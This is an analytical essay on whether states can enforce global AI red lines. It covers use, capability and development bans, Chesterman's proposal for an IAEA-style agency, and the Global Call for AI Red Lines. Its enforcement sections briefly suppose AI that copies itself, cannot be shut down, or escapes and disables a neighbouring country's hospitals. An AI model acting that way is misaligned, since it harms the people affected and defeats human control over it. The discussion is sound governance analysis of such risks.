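# Whether states can enforce global red lines on AI, and what collective action would require

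## What a red line on AI is and what it means to enforce one

A red line on artificial intelligence (AI) is a prohibition that its supporters want applied everywhere, without exceptions. Familiar proposals would ban weapons that kill without human control, AI that governments use to score their citizens, and AI that nobody can shut down. Chinese and Western scientists proposed a short list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Whether states could enforce a worldwide ban depends a good deal on the kind of ban.

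A red line differs from a risk threshold, although policy documents often conflate the two. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes thresholds as points, fixed in advance, above which extra safeguards become necessary. A developer who reaches a threshold can continue after adding the safeguards, whereas one who reaches a red line has to stop. The distinction is less clear in actual rules. The organisers of the Global Call count OpenAI's safety framework as an early red line, but its commitment to halt work on models with critical cyberattack abilities lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

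### Uses, capabilities and development

Some red lines are use-based, meaning they restrict what people do with AI. A ban on social scoring is one example. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) describes social scoring as a practice in which a government gives citizens a secret score for how well they comply with its norms. The ban binds whoever runs the system, here a public authority, and leaves the underlying software legal for other purposes. Evidence of a violation comes mostly from the authority's decisions and from people who lost a benefit or a permit and want to know why.

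A capability-based line covers what an AI system is able or inclined to do, whoever is using it. One clear example, from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Scientists in Beijing wrote the statement, and according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. This kind of line binds developers, and the evidence that one has crossed it comes from test results.

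A development line forbids anyone to build certain systems, regardless of what those systems would do. It is usually defined by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ beforehand. This draft treaty appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against building superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the same limit, which is low. It notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was only near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much compute. Other proposals set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposals and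 lists outright bans that start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A development line binds developers and the owners of large computing facilities. Much of the evidence is physical (chips and the buildings that house them), so an inspector could in principle find a violation before the forbidden model exists.

The kinds of line also differ in when a regulator can act. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, explains that penalties for a forbidden use typically come after the violation. For forbidden "behaviours", roughly what a capability-based line covers, a regulator can also set design requirements and demand certification before release.

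Governments have mostly prohibited particular uses of AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 127 prohibitions across twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability, and 13 a harmful outcome however it comes about. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones. These governments have been slowest to make capability-based prohibitions binding, which are the ones a regulator could test in advance. The count excludes the United States, China and all military rules.

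### The four steps of enforcement

To enforce any red line, somebody has to write a rule precise enough that it is clear what counts as a breach, then detect breaches, identify who committed them, and impose consequences. A ban on AI systems that pose as humans is a useful example, partly because campaigners have drafted it in more than one way.

The Global Call offers a use-based red line against AI posing as a human. It would prohibit anyone from using or deploying AI that leads people to believe they are dealing with a human and does not disclose what it is. The business or person running the system would be responsible for complying. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, includes a capability-based version that would require developers to build systems that never claim to be a real person or to have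 a physical presence, even when a user instructs them to.

Both versions leave some cases unclear. A chatbot that answers "yes" when a customer asks whether it is a person has clearly crossed the line, while one that introduces itself as software clearly has not. A telephone agent with a human name and a realistic cough is harder to classify, as is a character in a role-play that the user requested. *AI governance through global red lines* proposes setting one boundary for what is definitely acceptable and another for what is definitely not, then working through the cases in between until the remaining ambiguity is negligible.

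A ban on impersonation is probably one of the easier red lines to draft. Russell and co-authors list defamation, discrimination and advice on weapons of mass destruction as hard to define, but not impersonation. The Beijing statement includes a ban on AI acting to "unduly" increase its own power, which no tester could apply as written. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for how much help towards a biological weapon is too much, lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Self-improvement is also hard to define. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that any AI already involves some compiler optimisation, in which software automatically tunes other software.

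Violations of the ban on impersonation are hard to detect because the victim of a successful impersonation does not notice it. Complaints will come from people who spot a failed attempt or learn the truth late, perhaps after losing money. The capability-based version is easier to check, because a tester can ask a model a thousand times, in different languages and settings, whether it is human, and count the wrong answers before the model goes on sale. But a model that passes may still break the rule after release, because users search hard for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line.

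Legislators have given this step little attention. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and the percentages imply that only about eight of the 127 identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans, which come closest to red lines in the strict sense, are less likely than conditional ones to specify a means of detection, and 27 of the 39 specify none. The researchers found only one provision that matches the Global Call's line on impersonation, an advisory guideline in the United Arab Emirates to give notice when a system can convincingly pass for a human.

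Attribution means establishing which state, company or person is responsible for an act. Suppose a pensioner wires money to a "grandson" whose voice came from an AI model. One company trained the model, another built a calling service on top of it, and a customer of that service wrote the script. Under a use-based ban, the first suspect is the customer, while under a capability-based ban it is the company that trained the model. That company may reply that somebody altered the model after release. This will sometimes be true if the company published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone could have downloaded and changed them. Investigators would want call records, payment trails and the calling service's logs, which a court can order a domestic firm to hand over.

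Fines, damages and removal from the market look like adequate consequences for impersonation, since most of the harm occurs in individual cases small enough for a court to compensate. They would not be adequate for every red line. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that neither fines nor criminal penalties can deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control, and that developers should therefore have to prove safety before deployment. For red lines of that sort, most enforcement has to happen before a violation occurs.

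### Enforcement inside a state and between states

A government enforcing a prohibition against a company on its own territory can assign each of these steps to somebody. American agencies routinely enforce such prohibitions on ordinary products. Randolph and Rotenberg recall that the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and that the Food and Drug Administration banned powdered gloves as an unreasonable risk to health. A manufacturer that ignores such a ban faces officials and courts whose authority it cannot opt out of.

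Domestic enforcement can still fail. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's record of an expert workshop in London in December 2025, includes warnings that companies will lobby, threaten to withdraw their services, or join governments in invoking national security. Many governments also start from a weaker position. The jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have to govern models made by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax. They can set conditions for selling into their markets, which gives them some leverage, but much less than a company's home government has.

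No authority above states can inspect their laboratories, try them and punish them, as a government can at home. States are generally bound only by what they accept. The UN Security Council is a partial exception because it can impose obligations on all UN members, but the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, each have a veto there. States can also refuse to join a treaty or leave it later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and acquired them too, as the notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft acknowledge.

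Proposals for global red lines therefore rely on national governments. Under that draft treaty, each state promises to stay below the training limit itself and to stop every company on its territory from exceeding it. The organisers of the Global Call likewise expect a treaty to set common rules, national regulators to license and audit developers, and an international body to check compliance. Relying on governments to police companies complicates attribution, because if a forbidden training run is discovered, other governments would want to know before responding whether the government concerned ordered it, tolerated it or missed it.

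States' possible responses are also cruder than a fine. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends limited military action against a state that will not comply, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. No state would bomb a data centre over chatbots that pass for people. If the fraudster who cheated the pensioner works from abroad, the pensioner's government can ask the other government for the records and an arrest. If the other government declines, the pensioner's government can do little more than block the calls and complain.

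Even governments that want a red line to hold may not keep to it, because they face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back but each may gain by not doing so. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) writes that a company that sets itself a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind them, so voluntary limits benefit the companies that ignore them. Fauchet thinks the same holds for countries. A government can solve the problem among its own companies by binding them all at once, but nobody can do that for governments, so each has to judge what the others will do.

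Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A government can get that confidence without trust through verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, for example through inspections or audits of computer records. Verification is narrower than detection, since a journalist or a victim may detect a breach without any agreed system of checks. It does not include punishment, but many participants in The Future Society's workshop thought that red lines risk being purely symbolic without technical verification. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, expected that getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare".

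Experts and advocates disagree mainly about what could make governments keep to a red line they might gain by crossing, given that no authority stands above them. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman holds that states must enforce red lines themselves, with an international agency to coordinate them. The Global Call's signatories want governments to conclude a binding agreement now, while it is still possible to intervene. Sceptics expect competition between the great powers to undermine global prohibitions, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Others, including most participants in The Future Society's workshop, would build enforcement from coalitions and from national and regional laws, such as the EU's existing prohibitions, without waiting for a universal treaty.

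## The view that states must enforce the lines, coordinated by an international agency

Chesterman (2021), then dean of law at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that regulation, in the sense of public control, requires states to be actively involved. Chesterman proposes an international agency to coordinate their work and help enforce a small number of global red lines. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Chesterman considers comprehensive global regulation of AI unrealistic and probably undesirable, and would leave most uses of AI to national law and industry standards.

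### Why industry standards are not enough

Chesterman gives industry a large role, and would rely heavily on technical standards for risks that developers can reduce to an acceptable level. Standards change faster than legislation and give developers and regulators a shared vocabulary, such as the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for how much of the driving a car does itself. They also help courts decide whether a company behaved reasonably before an accident.

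Industry self-regulation falls short, in Chesterman's view, because the organisations developing AI are too numerous and varied to police each other. Only some would follow an industry code, much as the dark web developed alongside the ordinary Internet. Companies may also treat ethics as publicity. Google launched an external advisory council on technology in March 2019 and closed it less than two weeks later, after internal criticism and bad press. One council is limited evidence about a whole industry, but the case shows how easily a company can abolish its own overseer. Even a sincere industry body is at risk of regulatory capture, which happens when overseers come to identify with the organisations they oversee. Chesterman accepts that officials and judges can be captured too, so the risk is a much better reason to keep regulators independent than to prefer public regulators to private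 ones.

Chesterman argues that some risks call for prohibition. Managing a risk means tolerating some failures while keeping them rare and limited, but even one AI system that escapes human control and cannot be contained would be intolerable. The obvious candidates for a ban are therefore weaponised AI and uncontainable AI, and Chesterman doubts that industry self-restraint would preserve either ban. The paper offers little defence of prohibition. Few readers would object to banning uncontainable AI, but banning autonomous weapons is more controversial because they may give an army an advantage.

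Chesterman assigns enforcement to states because they can compel obedience and their officials answer to the public. In Chesterman's view, existing legislatures, agencies and courts can regulate most applications of AI, but legislators are slow, agencies struggle to match the private sector's expertise, and an appeal court may rule on a technology after it is obsolete. To deal with what these institutions miss, Chesterman suggests a national AI ombudsperson, an independent official who could open inquiries, demand documents and publish recommendations.

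States acting separately would still fail, because AI systems and the harm they cause cross borders. When the United States restricted stem-cell research in 2001, the research moved to other countries. An AI developer could likewise move to wherever the rules are weakest. Chesterman concludes that regulation based on territorial states is "not fit for purpose", although the same states have to enforce it. Both can be true if an international body provides common rules and information while governments provide the police and courts. But an agency without coercive powers cannot enforce the rules where a government refuses to cooperate.

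### How much depends on the definition of regulation

Chesterman's book *We, the Robots?*, which covers the same ground at greater length, defines regulation as public control of a set of activities and cites the sociologist Philip Selznick. Selznick defines it as "sustained and focused control exercised by a public agency" over activities that the community values. Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, quote this definition as one of the most widely used.

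Much of Chesterman's conclusion follows from that definition. If regulation must be the work of a public agency, a private body cannot regulate, however well it controls its members. The definition does not settle whether a private body could stop developers from building an uncontainable AI.

Other scholars define the word differently. Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, describes regulation as increasingly "decentred" from the state and defines it as any sustained and focused attempt to change others' behaviour according to defined standards. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber, is a regulator in Black's sense but not in Selznick's. Koop and Lodge examined how 101 heavily cited articles from six disciplines use the word. Only 14 percent defined it, while 96 percent associated regulation with public regulators and 35 percent with private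 ones. None ruled out private regulators. Ordinary academic usage therefore favours Chesterman's emphasis on public bodies but allows for private regulators.

Selznick's definition also fits red lines badly. Selznick limited regulation to activities the community values, largely to separate it from prohibition, and as Koop and Lodge note, this excludes most enforcement of criminal law. A total ban on autonomous weapons would not count as regulation under this definition. Chesterman's definition avoids the problem because it doesn't require the community to value the activity. It is also broader about who can regulate, since it includes self-regulation that a public body supervises and requires only some connection, "however loose", to state institutions.

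The definition therefore establishes only that a public body must back the control. Chesterman's stronger claim, that states must enforce red lines, also depends on a view about legitimacy and on evidence that private control fails. The view is that institutions that answer to the public should decide what to forbid. Someone who holds it could want states in charge even if private control worked well. As evidence, the 2021 paper gives examples but does not systematically compare private and public regimes. The cases in which private control has worked are a better test of whether it fails.

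### The best cases for self-governance

In the 1970s biologists drew a red line for themselves without waiting for governments. Gene-splicing was new and its dangers were uncertain, so American scientists called for a moratorium. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on guidelines that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. They "deferred" some high-risk experiments because nobody could guarantee containment, which in practice meant banning them. Many countries soon turned the guidelines into law or made them a condition of research funding, and experiments restarted. The people who best understood the hazard had stopped work and written usable rules, probably much faster than diplomats could have.

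A close professional community may also notice when a member misbehaves. Chesterman mentions that informal contacts among scientists helped reveal Russian and South African biological weapons programmes, and that academic gossip helped track the Nazi effort to build an atomic bomb.

Chesterman replies that Asilomar depended on conditions that AI research lacks. Almost all the biologists worked at public institutions and were confident that their colleagues would respect the moratorium, and most of the world's leading researchers could attend a single meeting. AI developers are scattered and compete commercially. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a later essay by Chesterman in Just Security, reports that academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The non-profit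 Future of Life Institute held a meeting at the same conference centre 42 years after the biologists and produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which include an effective prohibition on uncontainable AI. Chesterman describes them as one of dozens of such documents, which people have noticed but hardly treat as authoritative.

The biologists' guidelines also owed some of their force to governments and public funders, who made them binding. This fits Chesterman's argument fairly well, since experts wrote the rules and public bodies backed them. It also partly supports the advocates of self-governance, because the experts could stop work without waiting for a treaty.

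The Internet is a longer-running example. Since 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation incorporated in California, has coordinated the domain name system, which connects web addresses to the right computers. Governments, companies and technical experts all help run it. The arrangement avoids tying the Internet too closely to one state's interests, and avoids the bargaining in intergovernmental bodies that settles for the least every government will accept. When some governments and officials wanted the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to play a greater role in regulating online content, many of those involved feared that this would restrict the free flow of information. The legal scholar Jacob Turner has proposed an AI regulator modelled on ICANN.

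Chesterman answers that ICANN only coordinates names and resolves disputes about them. A network operator that ignores ICANN's assignments mostly harms itself, because its users can no longer reliably reach everyone else, so the system needs little policing. But a developer that crosses a red line may gain an advantage over those that respect it. Although ICANN is therefore good evidence that a private body can run shared infrastructure, it is weak evidence that one can enforce a prohibition its members are tempted to break.

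More recent proposals for self-governance include a public supervisor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for the most advanced AI, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit their models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* treats FINRA as a reasonable template but questions the funding. It compares a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that outside evaluators currently get access to models only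 at each company's discretion.

Hassabis's plan could count as public control under Chesterman's definition if the government really supervised the new body. This narrows the disagreement considerably, but it leaves open who could order a developer to stop. An American body would also have little power over developers who never sell in the United States. Company leaders have not settled these points. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies backed the idea without helping to work out the details.

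### Obstacles in international law

Relying on states raises difficulties of its own, which Chesterman groups under norms, attribution and consequences.

International norms start from consent, which a state can give in a treaty or through customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as legally binding. Without a treaty on AI, a government's main obligation would be the customary duty to ensure that activities under its control do not harm other countries. This is mostly a duty of due diligence, or reasonable care, and how much care is reasonable depends on the kind of activity, the scientific knowledge at the time, and the government's capacity. A government that has taken such care is not responsible for an accident or for the malicious acts of a rogue group. It then only has to notify the states that may be affected, and Chesterman points out that notification may come too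 late to avert a catastrophe.

Treaties can impose stricter duties. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage that an object launched from its territory causes on the Earth's surface, however careful the state was. Chesterman calls this an interesting model but does not propose copying it. A similar rule for AI would give governments a strong financial reason to watch their developers, but the same financial risk may make them hesitate to accept it.

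Rules on attribution determine when a state is responsible for what others do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, worked on them for half a century. A state is responsible for people and organisations that exercise governmental authority, even if they exceed that authority or disobey instructions. In Chesterman's reading, this would cover an AI system that a government agency or its subcontractor uses, even if the system went beyond its intended limits. A state is not directly responsible for private companies unless they are acting under its direction or control, but it can be responsible for failing to take due care over what they do.

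Suppose a private laboratory trains a model that escapes, copies itself onto computers abroad and disables a neighbouring country's hospitals. The laboratory's government would be responsible only for failing to take reasonable precautions, not for the attack itself. The neighbour would have to prove that failure, which is hard if nobody has agreed what precautions are reasonable for advanced AI. If the laboratory belonged to the army, the government would be responsible for the attack. Private companies build most of the leading models, so the weaker duty of care would probably apply in most cases. A treaty could help a good deal just by specifying what governments must check.

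Chesterman considers enforcement the biggest hurdle, but describes the weakness of international law on this point as "a feature, not a bug", because fewer states would accept stricter laws or join stronger institutions. Getting every state to accept a red line may therefore mean attaching no real penalty to it, and severe penalties may keep out the states that matter most. Chesterman's proposal eases this trade-off by keeping the agency's task small. States cooperate most easily on narrow, shared goals, as they did in protecting the ozone layer.

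### Making every AI system traceable

Investigators may sometimes be unable to connect an AI system with any state, company or person. Chesterman therefore proposes an additional red line, which would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that cannot be traced to a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation with legal rights and duties. That person would have to be identifiable as the system's owner, operator or manufacturer and have a presence in at least one state, so that some government could act against them.

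Aircraft already carry transponders that identify them in flight, and the European Union requires high-frequency trading algorithms to identify themselves. In September 2020, Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers of the AI systems they use, but Chesterman thinks registers would be unworkable on a large scale because they might have to list every computer program. An AI system could instead announce its identity, or carry a digital signature in its code that would be illegal to remove.

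This is a use-based line, since it restricts how people deploy AI, and it would make other red lines easier to enforce. It would work best against ordinary commercial operators, who can be found and have something to lose. A criminal could try to strip out the signature, particularly from a model whose weights are public. Chesterman concedes that sophisticated actors will evade any such scheme, and that identifying them forensically would be challenging and "perhaps impossible". The proposed agency would at least pool information about rogue systems. The IAEA has kept a comparable database since 1995, which helps investigators trace missing nuclear material. But governments resisted a proposal for an IAEA database of nuclear materials, partly because they feared being held responsible if terrorists used material of theirs. They could well have the same fear about AI, because the purpose of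 tracing a system is to identify who is to blame.

### The proposed agency and its nuclear model

The IAEA followed a more ambitious plan that failed. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving an international organisation exclusive control of atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the operation of power plants. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations, President Eisenhower suggested instead that states get access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for renouncing the search for the bomb. The IAEA began on that basis in 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, then formalised the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The IAEA verifies that the non-nuclear states keep their promise not to seek the bomb, while the nuclear powers promised only to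 negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Chesterman wants a comparable bargain for AI, in which states would share the technology's benefits widely and commit not to weaponise it. The leading states would have reason to agree because their lead will not last, and a world full of autonomous weapons would be unstable for them too. The bargain looks weaker than the nuclear one in at least one respect, because access is less of a reward. A country that wanted a reactor in the 1950s usually needed a foreign supplier, but anyone with an Internet connection can use a good deal of AI.

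The nuclear bargain also reassured the strongest states that they would not lose their military advantage. Chesterman finds no direct equivalent in AI to the recognised status of a nuclear power, and suggests smallpox as an alternative precedent. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories destroyed all known stocks of the virus except small quantities in the United States and Russia. It is unclear what the United States and China would keep under an AI agreement, and Chesterman observes that both are especially wary of being constrained by outside bodies.

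The agency would have limited authority and a graduated approach to enforcement. Its main red line would be weaponised AI, which Chesterman defines narrowly as lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" and more broadly as AI that poses a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. Chesterman thinks states could agree to ban lethal autonomous weapons if the ban also applied to their opponents, as they did with chemical and biological weapons. For uncontrollable AI, the most realistic prospect in 2021 seemed to be an agreement in principle that humans must keep control. Periodic reviews would then consider whether to limit research in light of progress towards general AI, which could perform any intellectual task that a human can. This starting point is much more modest than the training limits in later proposals.

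Like the IAEA, the agency could also develop safety standards. The IAEA's standards are not binding, but governments rely on them when they write national rules. The agency could receive warnings of emergencies and coordinate the response. Chesterman does not expect a government to readily admit that it has lost control of an AI system. The Soviet Union was slow to report the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, and states adopted a treaty requiring notification only afterwards.

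The nuclear analogy is less helpful on inspections. IAEA inspectors follow nuclear material, and Chesterman does not identify what AI inspectors would follow. The AI agency also could not force a state to comply. The IAEA depends on its members' cooperation and, in extreme cases, on the UN Security Council. It has about 2,500 staff and a budget of US$700 million, less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department. According to its official history, it was "essentially irrelevant" to the arms race between the nuclear powers during the Cold War. A similar agency for AI might restrain countries trying to catch up but have little effect on the two that lead.

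Chesterman also draws a lesson from the IAEA's governance. Its full membership meets once a year, but a smaller Board of Governors meets five times a year, supervises operations, appoints the agency's head and evaluates compliance. Chesterman credits this arrangement with making the IAEA more effective than most international organisations, which their members keep weak. An AI agency would need further mechanisms to involve industry, academics and activists, while still resting on the public authority of states. In the Just Security essay, Chesterman suggests that the greatest problem may be that international organisations are badly suited to direct participation by companies, which dominate AI. The essay offers two possible solutions, letting companies take part or breaking them up.

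### Chesterman's own objections and the 2026 version

Chesterman acknowledges that the nuclear analogy has serious limits. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials that are unevenly distributed, while "AI" is a vague term with a very wide range of uses. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and weaponised AI is likely to be neither. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy raised a related doubt in October 2026, judging in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is difficult to control.

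This objection is more damaging to some red lines than to others. Somebody with modest means can assemble an autonomous drone from commercial parts, so a ban on possessing such weapons would be hard to police. Inspectors can check computing hardware, as Chesterman recognises in the Just Security essay. The IAEA's methods may therefore suit a red line on AI development better than the weapons ban that Chesterman put first.

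A further objection is political. When Eisenhower addressed the United Nations, people were still suffering the effects of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments had negotiated the UN Charter during the Second World War. In 2021 there was no comparable evidence of AI's destructive power, and Chesterman expected that governments would find it difficult to agree on meaningful global regulation without it. The paper ends by suggesting that governments may have to create institutions hurriedly after the first true AI emergency to prevent another.

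Chesterman and Hall (2026) urged governments to act before an AI crisis occurs. They published their article, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, in July 2026, as governments gathered in Geneva for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and both had been involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. They consider the risks "no longer speculative" and point, among other things, to the cyber capabilities of recent AI. They argue that all states face the same problem of private companies developing the technology with minimal public oversight, and they reject the idea that China is the central obstacle.

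The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, help governments that lack expertise, and provide a trusted place to share information about the risks of the most advanced AI. It would not license every model. A coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could begin without waiting for the United States and China, although Chesterman and Hall think both will be indispensable in the long run.

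This is considerably weaker than the agency proposed in 2021. Chesterman and Hall do not mention red lines or inspections, and they do not ask states to renounce anything in return for the benefits. Chesterman may not have given up on those elements, since a newspaper article has little room for institutional detail. But the new version is open to a criticism Chesterman made of looser schemes five years earlier, that they lacked both "normative teeth" and the ambition to include every state. One of those schemes was the Global Partnership on AI, which Chesterman suspected was designed partly to exclude China. A coalition that shares test results could still be useful, and it might gain authority over time, as the IAEA did when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force thirteen years after the agency was founded.

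The Geneva meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), but it did not produce an agency. China has moved faster. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, according to an essay on Völkerrechtsblog that also argues from the precedent of the IAEA. A year later, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Magliveras, 2026). To enforce red lines as Chesterman first envisaged, any of these bodies would also need a treaty in which most states accept a specific prohibition, as the IAEA had from 1970.

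## The view that governments should conclude a binding agreement now

Some advocates want governments to negotiate such a prohibition now rather than wait for a disaster to persuade them. They differ widely on how much it should forbid. The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the broadest support and the least specific demands. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five red lines and proposed enforcing them partly through trade. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, went much further with a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

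### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Over 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed.

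The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Several, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work in the industry that the red lines would restrict. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. But the heads of state and ministers the campaign counts have all left office, so their signatures do not commit any government.

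The signatories want an agreement to be operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In their own list of next steps, the organisers hope only to begin treaty talks by that date, through either a UN General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement in which willing ministers launch them. Fifteen months was probably too short for much more, since American and Soviet negotiators spent nine years, on and off, on the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Governments look set to miss the deadline, because in late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was asking them to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

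The organisers want any treaty to include three things: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body set up by member states to oversee it. They suggest that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help with verification. National regulators would impose severe penalties on companies. The organisers do not explain what should happen if a government itself crosses a red line, which is a large gap for military uses.

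They offer ten illustrative lines. Six concern uses of AI:

- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- killing people without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- impersonating humans
- generating child sexual abuse material or secretly manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts

The other four concern what AI systems can do. They would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. They would also forbid AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, and AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

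Governments have already endorsed some of these lines. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither commitment came with inspections or penalties, so they are better evidence that governments will endorse a line than that they will accept its enforcement.

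### Agreement on domains and disagreement on lines

The campaign held six workshops in its first six months. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They see this as a sign that views on what is unacceptable may be converging.

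The evidence for convergence is fairly weak. At the London workshop in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed all six domains, but The Future Society's record of the workshop also includes AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The organisers chose the participants, who may have been unusually sympathetic to red lines. Schwab and colleagues found that the largest group of binding prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied falls outside the six domains, which leave out mass surveillance. They found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities.

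Agreeing on a domain also leaves most of the disagreement about where to draw the line unresolved. In London, some participants wanted strict bans to protect children from AI, while others feared that broad bans would violate children's freedom of expression. On loss of control, participants observed that AI already helps to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. On weapons, they doubted that an inspector could tell whether a human operator was making a real decision or approving whatever the machine recommended.

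The organisers avoid these disputes by endorsing no specific line and leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This has helped them recruit widely. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of claims about current AI, signed even though he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the statement. The text also never mentions human extinction; doing so would probably have put off some of the politicians. Leaving the drafting until later also allows specialists to do it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways to misuse AI for chemical weapons in March 2026, and its staff know far more about the subject than campaigners do.

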